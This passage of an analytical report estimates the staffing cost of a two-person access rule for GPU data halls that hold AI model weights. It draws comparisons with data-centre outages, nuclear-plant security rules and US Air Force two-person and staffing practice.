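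| Second-person work | Bought at $220 an hour | Employed directly |
|---|---|---|
| Low case, 16 hours a day | $1.3 million a year | $0.6 million (one post) |
| High case, 58 hours a day | $4.7 million a year | $2.3 million (four posts) |

Remote hands would still make sense for a small site with a few entries a week, provided the landlord had custodians. At a large site, the laboratory would do better to employ the custodians itself and buy occasional extra labor for work outside the protected halls. It would still need outside engineers for warranty and cooling work. A laboratory that rents computing can't simply bring in its own custodians, because the provider owns the servers and controls the right to enter.

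Occupying a whole building gives the laboratory more control over guards, facilities staff and landlord visits. According to Bloomberg Government, data center owners have largely set their own physical security requirements, while tenants who share a building also share responsibility when something goes wrong. But the SL5 draft allows areas with no network path to protected information in the same building, so a laboratory with one well-separated hall could comply without renting the rest. Paying for empty space to simplify escorting would be hard to justify when escorts for two visits a day cost less than $400,000 a year.

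A whole building is easier to justify when the laboratory needs most of the space anyway and has a long lease. The draft's protected areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding, which no tenant would want to build under an agreement that can end in 90 days. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends that companies involve security staff before signing a lease. At that stage, a laboratory can still choose another landlord if the first won't let it vet the night shift.

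## What happens in an outage or emergency when a second person is missing?

A custodian who misses a vendor visit usually leaves one server idle until the appointment is rebooked, but a custodian missing during an outage can delay the recovery of a whole hall. A single power fault can stop thousands of servers in several rooms at once, and the people who might act as second persons are often dealing with the same emergency elsewhere on the site. The queue calculations for routine repairs don't cover outages like this because they assume that faults arrive independently.

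### How long a hall lasts without cooling

Cooling failures leave the least time for a second person to arrive. Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so temperatures start rising as soon as the chillers that cool the building's water stop. Trane (2024), a chiller manufacturer, advertises a restart within two minutes of power returning. Trane says rival rooftop units may need up to 15 minutes, by which time servers could overheat and switch off. These figures come from sales material and don't cover liquid-cooled AI halls, for which there is no known published measurement.

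The heat that the cooling water can absorb roughly limits how long a hall can run after its chillers stop. If each of the 3,125 servers in one hall of the illustrative site draws 10 kilowatts, the hall produces 31 megawatts of heat. Warming a cubic meter of water by 10°C takes about 42 megajoules, which the hall produces in 1.3 seconds. If the pumps keep running, a cooling loop with 100 cubic meters of water therefore warms by 10°C in just over two minutes, and one with 700 cubic meters takes about 16 minutes. The real times would be somewhat longer because pipes and air also absorb some heat. If the pumps stop too, only the water already inside the servers can cool the chips, which must slow down or shut off much sooner.

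A custodian elsewhere in the building might arrive in time to help, but one at home can't. The site therefore needs software that cuts the servers' load automatically, whether or not it has a two-person access rule. The rule mostly affects how long the hall stays down afterwards.

### Thirteen chillers and three people

On the evening of August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney. The resulting voltage dip shut down chillers in several buildings, and 13 of the chillers didn't restart automatically, according to Microsoft's final review, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*. Staff had to restart them by hand on the roofs, one building after another. By the time they reached the last five, the water in their cooling loop was so hot that a protective mechanism blocked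 the restart.

Those five chillers served two data halls. Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) puts the voltage dip at 08:41 UTC, the first storage alerts at 10:30 and the decision to shut the halls down at 11:34. The halls kept running for almost three hours with reduced cooling. One standby chiller had started, but the halls needed at least four, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*. Staff shut down the remaining equipment remotely, which let the water cool. The chillers were running again at 12:12.

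In its preliminary review, Microsoft called the night staffing insufficient and said it had temporarily raised the team from three to seven. But in its final review, it concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers carrying the most heat. Those three were only the people available to reset chillers, and other operations staff were on site.

Microsoft's reviews don't mention a two-person access rule, so we can only infer what effect one would have had. It probably wouldn't have slowed the chiller restarts, because the chillers were on the roof, away from any model weights. But if Microsoft had counted those three people as second persons for the data halls, they would have been unavailable while they were on the roof. The illustrative site could have the same problem. Its night shift has two hardware technicians and two facilities operators, all vetted as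 custodians, which is normally enough for two pairs but leaves only one while the operators respond to a cooling failure.

The rule would have mattered more during the cleanup. Heat had damaged some of the storage hardware, and diagnostic data wasn't available because the machines were offline. According to Microsoft, quoted by iTnews, staff removed components and reseated them one by one to find the ones that stopped each machine from booting. They also had to put some faulty parts back temporarily to recover all the data. Seven people could do this on seven machines at once if they worked alone, but on only three if they worked in pairs.

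### When the network fails too

On October 4, 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours. Engineers couldn't log in remotely because the main network and its backup were both down, and the outage had broken many of their usual tools for investigating faults.

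During its six-hour outage, Facebook sent engineers to its data centers, where physical security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to get into, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access (Facebook, 2021). Facebook doesn't say how much of the outage was due to these delays, but it considers a slower recovery from a rare event worth accepting for better daily security.

A two-person rule would have required Facebook to get two authorized people into each site. That would have added little delay wherever the company was sending a team anyway. The delay could have been longer at a lightly staffed site, or if the staff roster, phones and door controls all depended on the failed network. This is again inference, but it suggests that sites could prepare cheaply by keeping a printed list of custodians with their home numbers and using doors that can check credentials without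 an outside connection.

A more recent Microsoft outage shows how much time there can be to find a second person. At 07:54 UTC on February 7, 2026, a transformer failed at a data center in the company's West US region. Generators started as designed, but a control fault kept them from taking over the load, and customers began losing service four minutes later as batteries ran out. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, staff were investigating by 08:07, had 90 percent of the racks running on generators by 09:31, and restored the rest by 11:29.

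Nobody could have called in a second person during those first four minutes. But if a custodian had been called at 08:07 and taken an hour to arrive, they would have been there 24 minutes before most racks had power. A pairing rule would probably have delayed this recovery only if someone had to enter a protected hall to restore power.

After power was restored, many machines in two storage units failed to boot and got stuck in a state that no automated process could fix. Staff had to recover them manually, and storage wasn't fully back until 19:05. The remaining computing servers took until 23:30. Microsoft doesn't say whether the manual work involved touching hardware. If it did, the number of pairs available over the following 12 hours would have mattered much more than whether one custodian was missing at the beginning.

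### Security before availability

RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of availability. Taken literally, this means the hall stays closed when a second person is missing, and the operator accepts the loss. RAND acknowledges that higher levels may require operators to give up some efficiency. But its study is about theft of weights and leaves protecting availability to other work, so RAND doesn't specify how long an outage operators should tolerate.

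The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as security objectives without ranking them. Its main use case is a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, where the models are worth more for internal research than for serving customers. An outage at such a site might not affect the public, but it would stop the research.

The draft also includes a caution from NIST that organizations using dual authorization should consider the risk of requiring two approvals "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety." The caution concerns safety risks from delays in approving commands, so it does not apply to requirements that two people be present in a room or to lost computing time.

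The control that requires two people in the room "at all times" has no emergency exception. If a technician were injured and unconscious, and so no longer counted as a second person, the rule would, probably unintentionally, forbid a colleague from staying with them while a third person went for help. The draft does allow for safety codes in one place, where it prohibits windows in protected areas unless a code requires them. An operator adopting the standard should still write its own emergency exception in advance.

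### How nuclear plants suspend security rules

US nuclear power plants have a written exception. The current text of 10 CFR 73.55(p), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lets a plant suspend security measures for two reasons. One is an emergency in which two conditions hold:

- the plant needs to act immediately to protect public health and safety; and
- no action that stays within the plant's license and would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

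The other reason is severe weather that endangers the security force, with a similar condition about alternatives.

The emergency clause builds on 10 CFR 50.54(x), a broader clause that covers departures from the license itself. A similar provision for reactors under the newer 10 CFR Part 53 rules allows "reasonable action" that departs from a license condition when the same two conditions are met.

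Operations staff, not the security department, decide whether to approve a suspension. At most nuclear plants, the lowest-ranking person who can approve one is a licensed senior operator. In severe weather, the operator must also get input from the security supervisor or manager. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice, cites the agency's 1983 position that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. The plant doesn't have to wait for them.

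The approver must be on site. NRC (2019) addressed this question in an exemption for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa involving certified fuel handlers, who qualify through a commission-approved training program. An AI operator whose procedure names only the chief security officer could similarly have no approver on site every night.

The plant must restore the suspended measures as soon as conditions permit. eCFR's *Notification of physical security events* requires it to notify the commission within four hours of discovery, and NRC guidance calls for a written report within 60 days of that notification for most such events. These details may change, since NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes more flexible security rules, including rules on event notifications.

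A copy of this clause would cover very few data center outages. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators may have to break a rule to keep it safe. Servers stop producing heat almost as soon as they lose power, so an AI operator facing a cooling failure can nearly always switch the hall off safely without breaking the rule. Fires, electrical accidents and medical emergencies would still qualify, but saving a training run wouldn't.

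A broader exception for expensive outages would cover nearly all large outages. The illustrative operator loses $274,000 an hour when the whole site stops, even at the low GPU price, so a shift supervisor would always have a good argument for letting one person in. A nuclear-style exception for safety, plus a mixed pair for urgent repairs, seems easier to defend than permission to enter alone whenever losses are large.

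### A procedure for the night shift

A coolant pipe might start leaking at three in the morning, when one of the two custodians on duty has gone home sick. The procedure should start with people's safety. Anyone may leave the hall at any time or enter it to rescue someone. Thiergart and colleagues require vestibules at every entry and exit, so the interlocked doors need an emergency release that works without power. They also ban wireless devices, so the hall needs wired phones or alarm buttons. Firefighters and paramedics shouldn't have to wait for an escort, though a guard can accompany them if it is safe.

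If nobody is in danger, the next step is to reduce the load or shut the hall down from outside. The SL5 draft makes this difficult because nobody can reach the servers' network from outside, and the two-person rule also covers rooms with workstations on that network. One operator alone in such a control room at night would already be breaking the rule. The site can avoid this by putting the power and cooling controls in an area with no network path to the weights. Cutting power loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is usually a small loss compared with overheated hardware. The operator should also exempt emergency shutdowns from dual authorization, since NIST's caution about dual authorization fits this case best.

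Operators should call in more custodians at the first alarm, before anyone knows how serious the fault is, because calling an hour late can keep a hall idle for another hour. If the extra custodians turn out not to be needed, the call costs a few hours of pay.

While waiting for them, the remaining custodian could enter with a guard. The draft requires someone to respond to intrusion alarms within 5 minutes where protected material is stored in the open, or within 15 where it is locked in approved containers. A hall of running servers presumably counts as open storage, so a guard should already be within five minutes' reach. This pair would break the rule under the two-custodian reading, because ordinary guards aren't custodians. The operator would have to approve such pairs in advance for named guards and limited tasks, such as closing a valve or isolating a rack. The guard may not understand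 the repair but can watch where the custodian goes and call for help if the custodian slips on the wet floor.

Every exception needs a record of who approved it, who entered, when they entered and left, and what they touched. The nuclear industry's four-hour deadline would work for notifying the chief security officer. Sixty days is too long to wait for the written review, because people might have entered the hall hundreds more times by then.

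After someone has been alone in a hall, the site also has to inspect it, and the cost depends on how well the site can show where the person went. Without usable camera footage, staff may have to check all 3,125 servers. At two minutes per server, a pair would need 104 hours. That is 208 hours of labor, or about $14,000 at the assumed custodian rate of $67 an hour. Sensors on the rack doors could reduce the check to a handful of servers. Even the full check costs much less than stopping one hall for an hour, which costs $68,500 or more, although an assessor might want more than two minutes spent on each server.

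### How many pairs does it take to restart four halls?

Suppose a power failure has stopped all four halls. Before the power comes back on, a pair has to spend an hour in each hall looking for leaks, tripped breakers and damaged equipment. Both the hour and the need for the check are assumptions. The table is also based on the assumption that each pair checks one hall at a time and that each hall restarts as soon as its check is finished. It includes only the computing lost after the first hour, because the checks would take that long even with four pairs.

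| Pairs on site | When the halls are ready | GPU-hours lost if each hall runs its own jobs | GPU-hours lost if one job needs all four halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | Two at 1 hour, two at 2 hours | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | Three at 1 hour, one at 2 hours | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | All at 1 hour | 0 | 0 |

Four people allowed to work alone could check all the halls in the first hour. Working in pairs, they need two hours. The rule therefore adds 50,000 to 100,000 lost GPU-hours to this outage, worth $137,000 to $274,000 at the low GPU price. If one of the four is missing, only one pair remains, and the last hall isn't ready until the fourth hour. One absence then adds another 100,000 to 200,000 lost GPU-hours, more than the rule adds when all four are present.

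A third pair doesn't help a job that needs all four halls, unless it can shorten the last check by sharing the work. The operator should therefore plan for either two or four pairs.

The electrical system may not allow all four halls to restart together. During Facebook's 2021 outage, power use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts, and the company worried that suddenly reversing the drop could damage electrical systems. Microsoft restored power at West US in stages. If the illustrative site can start only one hall every half hour, the halls start at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 hours at the earliest. Two pairs can check them all in time, so pairing adds no delay, but one pair still finishes an hour and a half late.

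Repairing the servers that don't come back takes longer. Suppose 125 servers, or 1 percent, fail to boot, and each needs half an hour of work by a pair. If ordinary faults have already used 20 of the site's 35 spares, the remaining 15 leave 110 servers to fix before a job that needs the full number can start. That would take one pair 55 hours, two pairs 27.5 hours and four pairs just under 14 hours. With a 10 percent spare pool like IBM's, the job could start without any of these repairs.

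Under the looser reading, two people in the same hall may work on different servers, so two pairs could also finish in just under 14 hours. After a power failure, each hall would have about 31 broken servers, enough to keep both members of a pair busy.

### Calling in more custodians

A site with two pairs on shift needs four more custodians to make four pairs. If each person on the call list has an 80 percent chance of arriving within an hour, calling four people brings in all four 41 percent of the time, and calling six brings in at least four 90 percent of the time. These figures assume that each person's arrival is independent of the others', which would not be true in a snowstorm or a regional power cut.

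Keeping custodians on call also costs much less than keeping extra people on shift. If the site pays six people $4 an hour each, roughly a tenth of a technician's wage, to remain available, it would spend about $210,000 a year. Four more round-the-clock posts would cost $2.3 million. The $4 rate is an assumption, and the $210,000 excludes overtime for callouts and the cost of vetting anyone who isn't already a custodian.

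The call list also has to leave enough rested people for the next day. If a site has 24 custodians and calls in six to join the four on shift, ten will have worked through the night and can't safely take the day shift. Repairs that take 27.5 hours span at least three 12-hour shifts. The site might do better to call in half the list immediately and tell the others to sleep.

Regular drills would give a site its own figures for these assumptions. Facebook said its "storm" exercises, in which it takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline, helped it restore services without further failures. An AI site could run a similar exercise at night without stopping the servers, sending one custodian home at the start and timing how long the first valid pair takes to reach each hall.

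## How do nuclear plants and nuclear material sites budget for paired staff?

The security budget of the US nuclear weapons complex has no line for the second person in a paired entry. How often the two-person rule applies varies widely between nuclear sites. It usually doesn't apply at American power reactors, but at sites with large amounts of weapons-usable plutonium or uranium, nobody may go alone into the rooms that hold the material, and each entry also takes up guards' time.

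### Power reactors pair people when there is a threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules for power reactors are meant to prevent sabotage of the core or the spent fuel. They give the most protection to "vital areas", which include at least the control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station. An authorized worker may normally enter these areas alone. eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* currently requires a plant to introduce a "two-person (line-of-sight) rule" for them only in response to a credible threat to the site or other credible information.

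The rest of the time, the plant relies on vetting and monitoring its workers, alarms on empty vital areas, and armed patrols. Contractors who come often can also qualify for unescorted access, and those who do don't need a second person.

A temporary two-person rule is cheap, but it can require extra staff even when nobody is entering a vital area. The central alarm station is a vital area that needs only one operator on duty, so a literal reading of the rule would require a second person there for as long as the threat lasted. For 30 days, that is 720 hours, or $48,000 at the $67 an hour assumed earlier for a custodian. Four extra round-the-clock posts would cost about $192,000 for the month, compared with $2.3 million for a year. A plant could probably cover a month with overtime, but it couldn't keep that up all year.

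Guards cost far more than this. A reactor site needs at least ten armed responders, two alarm station operators and one person with authority to direct security on duty at all times. None of them may have other duties that would interfere with these roles. At the relief factor used for the illustrative site, these 13 posts take about 63 employees.

| Minimum security posts at a reactor site | Posts | Hours a year | Employees |
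|---|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | 10 | 87,600 | 48.7 |
| Alarm station operators | 2 | 17,520 | 9.7 |
| Security director on shift | 1 | 8,760 | 4.9 |
| **Total** | **13** | **113,880** | **63.3** |

At the $67,000 a year estimated earlier for an ordinary guard, they would cost $4.2 million, but armed officers surely cost more. The month of pairing in the alarm station would add 0.6 percent to the hours.

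Plants that use mixed-oxide fuel need paired staff even when there is no threat. The fuel contains plutonium, so they have to guard against theft as well as sabotage. While the fuel is fresh, two people must be in sight of each other around the spent fuel pool whenever anyone needs access to the equipment that moves the fuel. At least one armed officer must also watch the fuel being moved. The rest of the time, the plant keeps the equipment locked or without power, so nobody needs to be there. If fuel handling took five 12-hour days, the second person and the officer would add 120 hours, or about $8,000 at the same hourly rate.

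None of these figures comes from the regulator, and the cost of pairing alone would be hard to work out from the history of the rules. Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) explains that the commission first imposed new security requirements by order after September 2001, then set out to write the generally applicable ones into its regulations. An estimate of what the 2009 rule added would therefore leave out any staff plants had already hired to comply with the orders.

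The rules also leave plants little room to argue that a measure costs too much. A plant may propose an alternative to a required measure if the alternative protects equally well. Vehicle barriers are the only measure for which a plant may argue that the protection doesn't justify the cost of full compliance. Under eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (March 2026), newer plants licensed under Part 53 may choose a different set of physical protection rules.

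### One entry, up to six people

The commission's rules are much stricter for sites licensed to hold large amounts of weapons-usable material. Staff may process or store it only in a "material access area", and access to such an area "shall include at least two individuals." According to eCFR, an entry involves several other people too:

- At least two armed guards stand at each entrance whenever it is in use.
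- A team of at least two people, who have no access to the area themselves, searches all tools, equipment and trash that leave it.
- Everyone who leaves goes through at least two separate searches, although the second can be random where the material is alloyed or encapsulated.

Two technicians replacing a pump need at least two guards at the door, plus two more people if the guards don't also search the tools. The guards are a cost of access control and would be there even if one technician could go in alone. But anyone modeling a GPU hall on a nuclear site should decide whether to copy them, because they can cost more than the second technician.

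A regulator would estimate the cost of this entrance by multiplying the number of posts by the hours and the labor rate, then adding one-off costs. The table does this for one entrance with two guards. The lower labor rate is $67,000 a year for an ordinary guard, and the higher is $313,000, an average for the weapons complex that includes more than pay. The one-off costs are based on an assumed 40 hours of initial training for each of ten guards and 200 hours of writing procedures.

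| Two guards at one entrance | Hours | Employees | Cost at $67,000 | Cost at $313,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open around the clock, per year | 17,520 | 9.7 | $650,000 | $3.0 million |
| Open 10 hours on 250 weekdays, per year | 5,000 | 2.8 | $190,000 | $870,000 |
| Training and procedures, once | 600 | – | $22,000 | $104,000 |

The one-off cost is small compared with a year of wages. Opening hours matter much more, since closing the door at night and on weekends saves 71 percent. A nuclear site can often do that because it decides when to process material.

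### The Department of Energy drops its standard wording

The Department of Energy sets the rules for its own sites, including the weapons laboratories and plants. Its *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) required "two-person rules or equivalent surveillance" whenever material in the top two categories was outside secured storage and whenever staff opened or closed a storage area.

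The categories depend on the type and quantity of material. For plutonium metal, Category I starts at 2 kilograms and Category II at 400 grams. Below 400 grams, only one person had to attend the material when it wasn't in locked storage. A laboratory could therefore avoid pairing by working with 350 grams at a time. But if someone could plausibly gather several such batches into a larger one, the stricter category applied to all of them.

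The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), approved on August 5, canceled this order along with the department's physical protection order and several others. The replacement doesn't mention a two-person rule. Each site now proposes its own measures in a security plan, which a federal official must approve and the department can then enforce with civil penalties. The department says it abandoned "one-size-fits-all methods" partly to control costs. Its nuclear energy office made a similar change a year earlier in *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025).

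Sites may all still be pairing staff, because requirements already in a contractor's contract stay in force until someone formally changes them, and a site can keep the two-person rule in its new plan. But a site that wants to replace the second person with cameras in some rooms now has to persuade its own approving official instead of obtaining an exception from a department-wide rule. By contrast, the SL5 draft has one fixed wording for every laboratory.

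### Who pays for the witness?

The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1194-2011* (2011), a technical standard on nuclear material control with a newer 2019 edition, advises against using a site's existing guards as the second person to witness custodians' or process work. Both people need suitable training and no conflicting duties. They must be placed so that they can see each other or the material without obstruction, and they must be able to detect incorrect procedures as well as unauthorized ones.

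If sites follow that advice, the second person is usually another operator or technician, whose pay probably comes from the production budget. The security budget would then leave out most of the cost of pairing, but it still gives a sense of scale. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, part of its fiscal 2027 budget request, includes $1.306 billion for security at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex.

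| NNSA security budget, $ million | 2025, enacted | 2027, requested | 2031, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 545 | 689 | 770 |
| Physical security systems | 190 | 251 | 258 |
| Program operations and planning | 106 | 155 | 161 |
| Personnel security | 64 | 83 | 89 |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | 53 | 65 | 66 |
| Information security | 72 | 62 | 68 |
| **Total, excluding construction** | **1,030** | **1,306** | **1,413** |

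Security is about 4 percent of the National Nuclear Security Administration's total request of $32.8 billion. None of these budget lines is the cost of pairing staff. Congress may approve different amounts.

Protective forces account for just over half of the security request. The complex has more than 2,200 protective-force officers, enough to fill about 450 round-the-clock posts at the relief factor of 4.87. Dividing the $689 million by 2,200 gives the $313,000 per officer used above. This figure averages the whole budget line, so it overstates the cost of adding one officer. It still suggests that the $67,000 estimate would be far too low for an armed guard who has to pass regular fitness tests and take part in exercises. Funding for the force has risen by about a quarter since 2025. The department attributes the latest increase in its security request partly to higher pay rates for officers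 and other contractor staff, which would also affect paired technicians.

The personnel security budget line, which covers work on security clearances among other things, provides a rough check on the $9,000 vetting allowance for each custodian. It comes to about $1,400 a year for each of the roughly 60,000 people at the sites. Many of them presumably need only light vetting, and other budgets may cover some of the cost for the rest, so $9,000 for the top tier looks possible but isn't confirmed.

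### Fewer rooms, fewer entries

Nuclear sites can reduce these costs by shrinking the area they have to protect. Y-12, the weapons complex's uranium plant in Tennessee, received $54 million in fiscal 2025 for a project to reduce its protected area. The budget doesn't include an estimate of the savings. At the average of $313,000 per officer, one round-the-clock post costs $1.5 million a year, so removing between three and four posts would recover that year's funding in ten years. The project's full cost is probably higher than $54 million, since its project number dates from 2017.

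Moving material into fewer places has a similar effect. The NNSA is removing excess material from crowded storage areas and reducing the inventory in an old uranium building at Y-12 that it wants to stop using. Security is only one reason for this work. Savings on guards alone would not justify the replacement building, which costs $10.35 billion and should be complete in 2032.

Sites also save money by keeping people out of material access areas. The commission allows entry only for work that requires access to the material or its equipment, or for necessary maintenance. An empty area needs locks and alarms, and vaults with the most sensitive material also need cameras that both alarm stations watch. Nobody has to stand inside, so the nuclear rule resembles the occupied-room reading of the SL5 draft, not the standing watch. The 2011 standard adds a little work on each day an area is used.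 If anyone enters a Category I area, staff must check every room entered for signs of missing material. On a workday when nobody enters, they only need to check and record the status of the alarm system.

Under the 2011 standard, a video system may replace the second person on a routine round that one person would normally make, but only if an alarm and a response would come before that person could reach the material. A camera that only records therefore wouldn't qualify. The site must test the system extensively and keep testing it.

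Nuclear sites often give the required second person useful work. Two people must pack material for shipment and certify its weight and seals, and the commission requires at least two trained people for repairs to security equipment. A second person can also save work when a worker accidentally breaks one of the numbered seals that show whether someone has opened a container. In a Category I or II area, the site normally has to verify the contents after such an accident. But if two authorized people who know the procedures saw it happen, they can fit a new seal without that check, which may avoid a measurement that would have taken longer than the original job.

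The department now also tells contractors to enroll as few people as operations allow in its Human Reliability Program, which covers staff in the most sensitive positions. This saves on vetting but makes absences harder to cover.

Sites must also pay to find lapses. The commission requires an independent security review at least every 12 months at sites with weapons-usable material and every 24 months at reactors. The department distinguishes a violation, which involves an actual or suspected loss, from an infraction, a procedural failure that caused no loss. One person found alone in a room with nothing missing would presumably count as an infraction. An AI operator will need a similar distinction, or it could end up opening a major investigation every time someone arrives late at the hall door.

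### What carries over to a GPU hall

The largest difference is how often people go in. A vault may stay shut for days, and staff can open it by appointment. If it were open for an hour every weekday, the second person would spend 250 hours a year there, which would cost about $17,000. In a room where a crew processes material all day, colleagues already work side by side and can watch each other at little extra cost.

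A GPU hall has neither advantage. Staff enter each hall at the illustrative site an average of 4 to 14 times a day, often for a job one technician could do, and many of the faults happen at night. Across the site, that is 5,840 to 21,170 paired entries a year. If each lasts an hour, the second person's time costs $390,000 to $1.4 million a year, not counting the hours spent waiting between faults. A budget based on a nuclear site's rarely opened vault would greatly underestimate the cost of the rule.

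Copying the guards would be worse, because posting two at each of the four hall entrances around the clock would take 39 employees, as many as the standing watch. They would cost $2.6 million a year at an ordinary guard's pay, or $12 million at the weapons complex's average. Guarding the doors only during visits would take 32 hours of labor a day in the low case, as much as the pairs themselves, if visits to the same hall didn't overlap. The SL5 draft doesn't call for these guards, and most operators would do better to spend the money on locks, sensors and a third custodian.

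The nuclear exception for video would be more useful. The 96 daily sweeps for intruders are the kind of routine round that the 2011 standard describes, and pairing the guards on them takes about 5 employees. If every rack were locked and fitted with an alarm that brought a response in time, an assessor could reasonably accept a tested video system as the second person. The SL5 draft would probably have to be reworded first, because it calls for two individuals to be present. The exception wouldn't cover repairs, because a technician who has opened a server already has access to what the rule protects.

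Quantity limits don't work well for AI data centers either. A site that handles less plutonium at a time can drop to a cheaper category, and it can weigh and count the material afterwards to check whether any is missing. Nobody has set an equivalent threshold for a fraction of a model's weights. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory at the end of a shift could show that no drive was missing, but not what a technician had copied. A GPU site therefore can't use inventories to justify fewer witnesses.

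## How do military and classified government sites budget for paired staff?

Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about 13 positions under the US Air Force's staffing formula, compared with just under 10 at the illustrative site's relief factor. The Air Force adds the second guard by changing the crew size from one to two, so the cost has no separate budget line. The cost is easier to see in classified construction, where some contractors sell escorts and surveillance as a separate service.

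### Two people who can catch each other's mistakes

The U.S. Air Force applies a "two-person concept" in no-lone zones around nuclear weapons and their critical components. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires both members of a pair to be able to promptly detect an incorrect or unauthorized act. Both must also hold a reliability certification, be trained in nuclear safety and security, know the rules for the task, and be designated to perform it.

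The Air Force's wording settles several questions that the SL5 draft leaves open. Someone without these qualifications may enter only with a two-person escort team, which matches the two-custodian reading. The guard controlling the entrance can't count as one of the pair inside. Two people with interim certifications can't form a pair, but the rule doesn't bar either of them from pairing with a fully certified colleague. An AI site with a similar rule could put new custodians to work during vetting, as long as it never paired them with each other.

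The Air Force is more lenient about continuous presence. When at least three people are inside, one may go out of sight, for example to use a lavatory, if the weapon can't be accessed from there. A lapse counts as a violation only if someone had an opportunity to tamper while alone. Critical components can also sit unattended in a vault, provided no one can open it alone and its motion and door sensors report to a monitoring room that is always staffed. This is close to the occupied-room reading, with one alarm post replacing the people inside.

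Unlike the SL5 draft, the Air Force's two-person rule has an emergency exception. Staff may depart from the rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon or critical component, but they must report the departure afterwards. War exercises don't count as emergencies.

### Keeping people certified

The certification comes from the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists criteria such as mental alertness, emotional stability and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty." Air Force guards belong to a parallel program for armed personnel.

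People who never enter a no-lone zone do much of the work. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires a certifying official to observe each certified person frequently and a reviewing official to oversee the certifying official. Medical staff check health records for anything that could affect reliability. Units, installations, clinics and major commands have monitors to run the program. Many of these people presumably have other duties, so their time on the program is hard to separate from the rest of their work.

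Certified military personnel take a drug test every calendar year. If a doctor prescribes one of them a sedating drug that could impair judgment, the certifying official must hear about it immediately and may suspend that person from nuclear duties. Anyone who goes unobserved for more than 60 days while on leave or deployment needs a records check and an interview before returning. A private operator could copy the interview but would have much less access to its custodians' medical records.

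The Defense Department's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, excerpted by The President and the Bomb, calls for reinvestigation every five years as well as continuous evaluation. The SL5 draft's rescreening interval is much shorter, at 13 months. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the department was revising the program to address monitor training, vague screening criteria, peer reporting and periodic reinvestigation.

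The services report to the Pentagon on the program every year, but no current public total of certified people is known. The program, like the Department of Energy's, limits certified positions to the minimum the mission requires.

### How a post becomes 13 positions

The U.S. Air Force's *Manpower and Organization Standard Work Processes and Procedures* (2024) explains how to calculate the staff for a post. As with the relief factor, analysts divide the hours of coverage by the hours that one person is available, here counted by the month. In simplified notation, the number of positions is

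$$N = \frac{C \, D \, (H + S\,t) \, W}{M - q - r}$$

The numerator is the coverage. *C* is the crew size, *D* the days per week, *H* the hours per day, *S* the shifts per day, *t* the extra hours needed before and after each shift, and *W* the average number of weeks in a month. In the denominator, *M* is the man-hour availability factor, the average hours a month a person is available for primary duties after leave, medical care, training courses and similar absences. The Air Force then subtracts *q*, the monthly hours of training needed to stay qualified for the post, and *r*, the hours lost when a reliability program suspends or disqualifies people.

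In the manual's example, two guards are on duty at all times, in three shifts a day. Each guard spends 40 minutes per shift on tasks such as collecting and returning weapons, so keeping two on duty takes 2 × 7 × (24 + 3 × ⅔) × 4.348 = 1,583 hours a month. Qualification training takes 18 hours per person a month, and the arming program takes another 7.3. The result is 12.886 positions, which implies an availability factor of about 148 hours a month, or 1,777 a year.

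The table recalculates the example with that implied factor, adding one requirement at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Positions for one guard | Positions for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour coverage and ordinary absences | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Plus 40 minutes of extra tasks per shift | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Plus 18 hours of qualification training a month | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Plus 7.3 hours a month for the arming program | 6.4 | 12.9 |

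The first row nearly matches the illustrative site's 4.87 employees per post. The rest of the difference comes from the extra tasks, training and certification. Custodians wouldn't need weapons training, so the full Air Force figure would probably overstate the staff a GPU site needs.

The hours lost to suspensions are more relevant, because the SL5 draft also allows an operator to suspend a custodian's access. If each custodian lost 7.3 hours a month, productive time would fall from 1,800 hours a year to about 1,712, and the relief factor would rise to 5.1. A site that needed 24 custodians would then need 25. At $67 an hour, the lost time would cost up to $5,900 per custodian a year, on top of the $9,000 vetting allowance. The cost might be lower, since a suspended custodian could still work outside the protected halls. The 7.3-hour figure comes from guards outside the nuclear force, so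 AI custodians could lose more or less time.

Older Army guidance gives lower staffing figures because it deducts less time. *Civil Service Employees*, from a training text for military police, assumes 1,736 productive hours a year for a civilian guard. *Manpower Requirements*, from the same text, uses 1,874 for a soldier. A round-the-clock pair would therefore take 10.1 civilians or 9.3 soldiers. According to the text, its figures are only for planning, and each guard force needs its own calculation.

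### Idle time and overtime

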